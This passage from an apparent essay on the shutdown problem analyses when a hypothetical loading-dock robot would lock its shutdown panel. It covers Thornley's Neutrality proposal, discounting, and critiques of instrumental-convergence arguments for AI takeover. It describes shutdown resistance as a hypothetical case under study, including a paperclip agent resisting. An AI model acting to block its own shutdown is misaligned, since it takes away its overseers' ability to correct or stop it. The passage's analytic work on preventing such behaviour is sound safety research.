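The same comparison works for the loading-dock robot. Suppose shutdown could come at any step from 1 to 50, locking the panel makes early shutdown less likely, and the robot values being at the dock when it shuts down. If shutdown comes at step 20, 21 or 22, the robot is at the dock only if it left the panel alone. If shutdown comes at any other step, the two choices are equally good. A neutral robot should therefore leave the panel alone, even without a discount.

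If shutdown could come only at step 10 or step 50, the two choices would tie at both times, and Neutrality wouldn't determine which one the robot makes. Any preference for earlier arrival would break the tie in favour of leaving the panel alone. An ordinary discounting robot leaves the panel alone only if γ is below about 0.965, but a neutral robot does so for any γ below 1.

Neutrality leaves many other choices open, so Thornley derives a stronger condition for making the agent useful. Under it, the agent adds up its utilities for the possible shutdown times without weighting them by probability. Suppose one action earns the user $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, while an investment earns nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late. The total is 2 for the first action and 3 for the investment, so the agent invests.

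If this rule counts all 50 shutdown times equally, the total is the average number of steps the robot spends at the dock. That is the dwell-time rule, which gave 41.4 for the short route and 31 for the long one, so the robot should take the short, risky route even if it is almost certain to stay on until step 50. The rule has turned a preference about the final state at each possible length into a preference for spending time at the dock. Thornley's method lets a designer give the shutdown times different weights, so putting more weight on late shutdowns could make the robot take the safe route instead.

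Thornley argues that neutral agents won't resist shutdown because resistance almost always uses resources that the agent could spend on its goal. There is an exception when a paperclip-making agent's survival after resisting is evidence that it is powerful and can expect to make many more paperclips. Thornley expects this exception to matter little, partly because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little into resisting.

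A goal that the agent can fully achieve is another difficult case. A robot already at the dock has nothing more useful to do, so locking the panel may have no downside for it if it can do so from where it stands. Neutrality then gives it no reason to leave the panel alone. Thornley suggests giving resistance a downside, for example by training the agent to dislike it. Even a weak dislike would then give the robot a reason not to lock the panel. The experiments on trajectory length tested whether training can produce the required lack of preference, but they didn't include a robot that had finished its task and had time left.

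### Which conclusions survive

The robot example supports a limited version of the claim about instrumental convergence. An agent has a reason to prevent its own shutdown if shutdown would lower its expected score by more than preventing it would. This can be true whether a robot values early arrival or only where it ends up, so the claim doesn't require a utility over final states. But having a goal to reach isn't enough to give an agent this reason, since a tight deadline or a penalty that stops at shutdown can remove it.

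An argument for catastrophe needs much more than this. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. A robot that values only the dock has no competing concerns because its objective is very simple. Thorstad argues that more capable systems, trained on a wide range of human knowledge, are less likely to have such crude goals.

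One agent's power also needn't harm others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses by it. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, as when the robot wants to stay at the dock and a worker needs to move it.

How far an agent should go to make success more certain depends heavily on how it values time. Suppose the robot already has a 99.9% chance of reaching the dock and could raise it to 99.99% by taking 9,000 steps of further precautions. If it values only being at the dock at some much later date, it should take those precautions. If it instead gets a reward on arrival, discounted at γ = 0.999, the same improvement doesn't justify a delay of even one step. The argument that agents will keep seeking more control therefore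 applies best to agents that care only about the distant future, and a robot trained with an ordinary discount factor isn't such an agent.
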